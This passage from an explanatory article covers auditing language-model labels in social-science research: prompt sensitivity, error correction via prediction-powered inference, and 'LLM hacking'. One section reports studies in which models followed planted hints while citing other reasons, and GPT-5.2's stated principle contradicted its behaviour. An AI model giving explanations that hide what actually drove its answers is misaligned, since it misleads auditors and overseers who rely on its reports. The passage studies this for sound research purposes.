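The prompt's wording can affect the headline figure as much as it affects individual labels. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), changing the prompt moved a Mistral model's estimate of the share of posts against abortion from 37.1% to 53.9%. The human labels put the share at 67.5%, so every one of those prompts gave too low a figure, and similar results across prompts would not have shown that the estimate was accurate. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that rewording changed labels more on interpretive tasks than on tasks that depend on factual knowledge. Deciding whether a family ritual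 is religious seems closer to an interpretive task.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A model's explanation of why it flagged a post is weak evidence of what caused the label, though it can be useful and is much quicker to get. The explanations in the NEH case came too late to influence the verdicts, but reasoning that comes before an answer can also leave out what mattered. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which researchers planted a hint or another biasing feature in a question. Models often followed it but gave other reasons for their answers. Chen and others (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

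The most favorable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The 18 models they tested made yes-or-no judgements, for example about whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation:

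*gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)*

If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of the 30 possible percentage points, or 33%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations were informative. They were also more useful than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained this as a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, though someone who had read only the explanation would have expected it to let the car continue.

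Models are worse at identifying the change that would reverse their answer, which an auditor looking for a marker wants to know. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), seven models predicted from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. When asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, they succeeded 97% of the time on average, but often changed far more than necessary. They succeeded only 36% of the time when asked for the smallest change.

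Both experiments used short profiles with a few fixed features, so the exact rates may not apply to social media posts. Still, an auditor doesn't need to rely on the model's explanation of a label. If the explanation for flagging the candle post is that the post describes mourning, the team can delete "at church" and see whether the label changes.

### When misses become findings

Suppose the team now compares two communities on the site, each with 5,000 posts. Each has 730 posts about religion (14.6%), but 650 of community A's are explicit, compared with 294 of community B's. With the recall rates from the audit and 90 false positives in each community, the model flags about 728 posts from A and 472 from B. The team would report that religion comes up in 14.6% of A's posts and 9.4% of B's. This difference would be highly statistically significant, but it would come entirely from how explicitly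 the two communities write about religion.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, found something similar with real data. They used tweets by US legislators to compare how often each party was uncivil, adjusting for chamber and gender. With human labels, the estimates showed that Republicans were uncivil less often than Democrats. They then replaced the human labels with those from ten combinations of language model and prompt. All ten showed Republicans as uncivil more often, and eight of these results were statistically significant.

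In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how common such errors are. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published research with 18 models and several prompts per task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. They define "LLM hacking" as reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether intentionally or not.

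The conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the comparisons where human labels showed none, and missed 32% of the differences that human labels showed. A dishonest researcher could produce false findings much more often by choosing the model and prompt that gave the desired result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%.

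The 31% compares with about 53% for completely random labels on the same measure. Many of the errors were near the conventional threshold for significance, where a small change in the data can reverse the result even with human labels. The researchers also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so the tasks were probably easier than real ones, and the newest models of 2026 came out too late to be tested. High accuracy alone did little to prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, a model scored 93% on weighted F1 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

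Some conclusions hold whichever model is used. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalyzed a trial of a reading program, using language models to score the pupils' essays. The program's estimated effect was positive and significant with every model's scores, though its size varied considerably.

Taking a majority vote among several models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In the data on legislators' tweets, pairs of the five best language model setups shared an average of about 52% of their combined errors, compared with the 13% expected if the errors were independent. All five misclassified the same 298 tweets, roughly a tenth of the collection. RoBERTa, the smaller model trained on labelled examples, got 182 of those right.

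### Correcting the estimates

The coded sample can do more than measure the errors. It can also remove their average effect from later estimates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the basic method, which is closely related to an older technique from survey research. For a share, with a simple random sample of coded posts, it is:

*corrected share = share the model flags in the collection − (share the model flags in the sample − share the coders label religious in the sample)*

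Suppose the team had coded 500 posts drawn at random from the whole collection. The model flagged 11% of them, and the coders judged 13.6% to be religious, so the model's share was 2.6 points too low. Adding 2.6 points to the 12% that the model flagged in the whole collection gives a corrected share of 14.6%. The coders' labels alone would have given 13.6%. The corrected estimate is better because it accounts for the sample happening to contain a slightly smaller share of flagged posts than the collection. With the error rates in this example, the correction also narrows the margin of error from about 3 points to about 2.

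The actual audit sampled flagged and unflagged posts at different rates, so it needs a version with weights. Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, gives every coded post a corrected label:

*corrected label = model's label + (coders' label − model's label) ÷ probability that the team coded the post*

Uncoded posts keep the model's label, 1 for religious and 0 for not. (The full method replaces this label with a prediction from a second model, trained on the coded posts to correct for the first one's errors.) A missed religious post had a 1 in 22 chance of being sampled, so its corrected label is 0 + 1 × 22, or 22. A false positive had a 1 in 6 chance, so its corrected label is 1 − 1 × 6, or −5. Adding up all 10,000 labels gives 1,200 − 30 × 6 + 20 × 22 = 1,460, the same total as before.

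A label of 22 or −5 means nothing for a single post, so the method can't help a moderator decide what to remove. But the corrected labels have the right average, so the team can use them in comparisons and regressions. Averaging them within each community would remove the false difference between A and B, apart from chance. With this sample, the margin of error for the difference would be about 4 points, so the team would probably miss a real difference of 2 points.

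Tests on existing datasets support the method. In a misinformation dataset, a language model's labels were 77.6% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true share only 0.6% of the time. With 100 human labels and the correction, the intervals contained it 96.2% of the time. In the data on legislators' tweets, the correction brought all ten reversed results to within about 0.02 of the estimate from human labels.

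These guarantees depend on how the team chose the coded posts. Every post must have a known chance of selection above zero. Coding whichever posts are newest or easiest invalidates the correction, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, add that using the same labelled data to train a model and to correct its output makes the confidence intervals too narrow. If the team used its 600 posts to improve the prompt, it would need to code new posts for the correction.

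Even with the correction, the model's labels aren't always worth using. With a tenth of the tweets coded, the human labels alone gave a confidence interval 0.25 wide. Adding the best language model's labels and correcting them widened it to 0.30, and the worst model's widened it to 0.46. Baumann and colleagues similarly found that 1,000 human labels without any model led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any combination of human and model labels. The corrections they tested prevented most false findings but missed many more real differences.

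One remedy is to multiply the model's labels by a weight in the formula. A weight of 1 gives the basic correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, with a suitable weight, the result is no less precise than one based on human labels alone. However, a poor model's labels still save hardly any human coding.

Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models, prompts and hypotheses in advance and reporting every combination tested, so that it is harder to pick a convenient result. The hypothetical team would also register its definition and sampling plan, and publish the share of religious posts under both prompts.

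No correction can fix the coders' own mistakes. If the audit had used the coders who recognized only 8 of the 18 implicit posts, the corrected share would have been 12.4% (95% confidence interval: 10.9% to 13.9%). That interval includes the model's 12% and excludes the 14.6% that the more knowledgeable coders found, so the audit would have appeared to confirm the model's figure.
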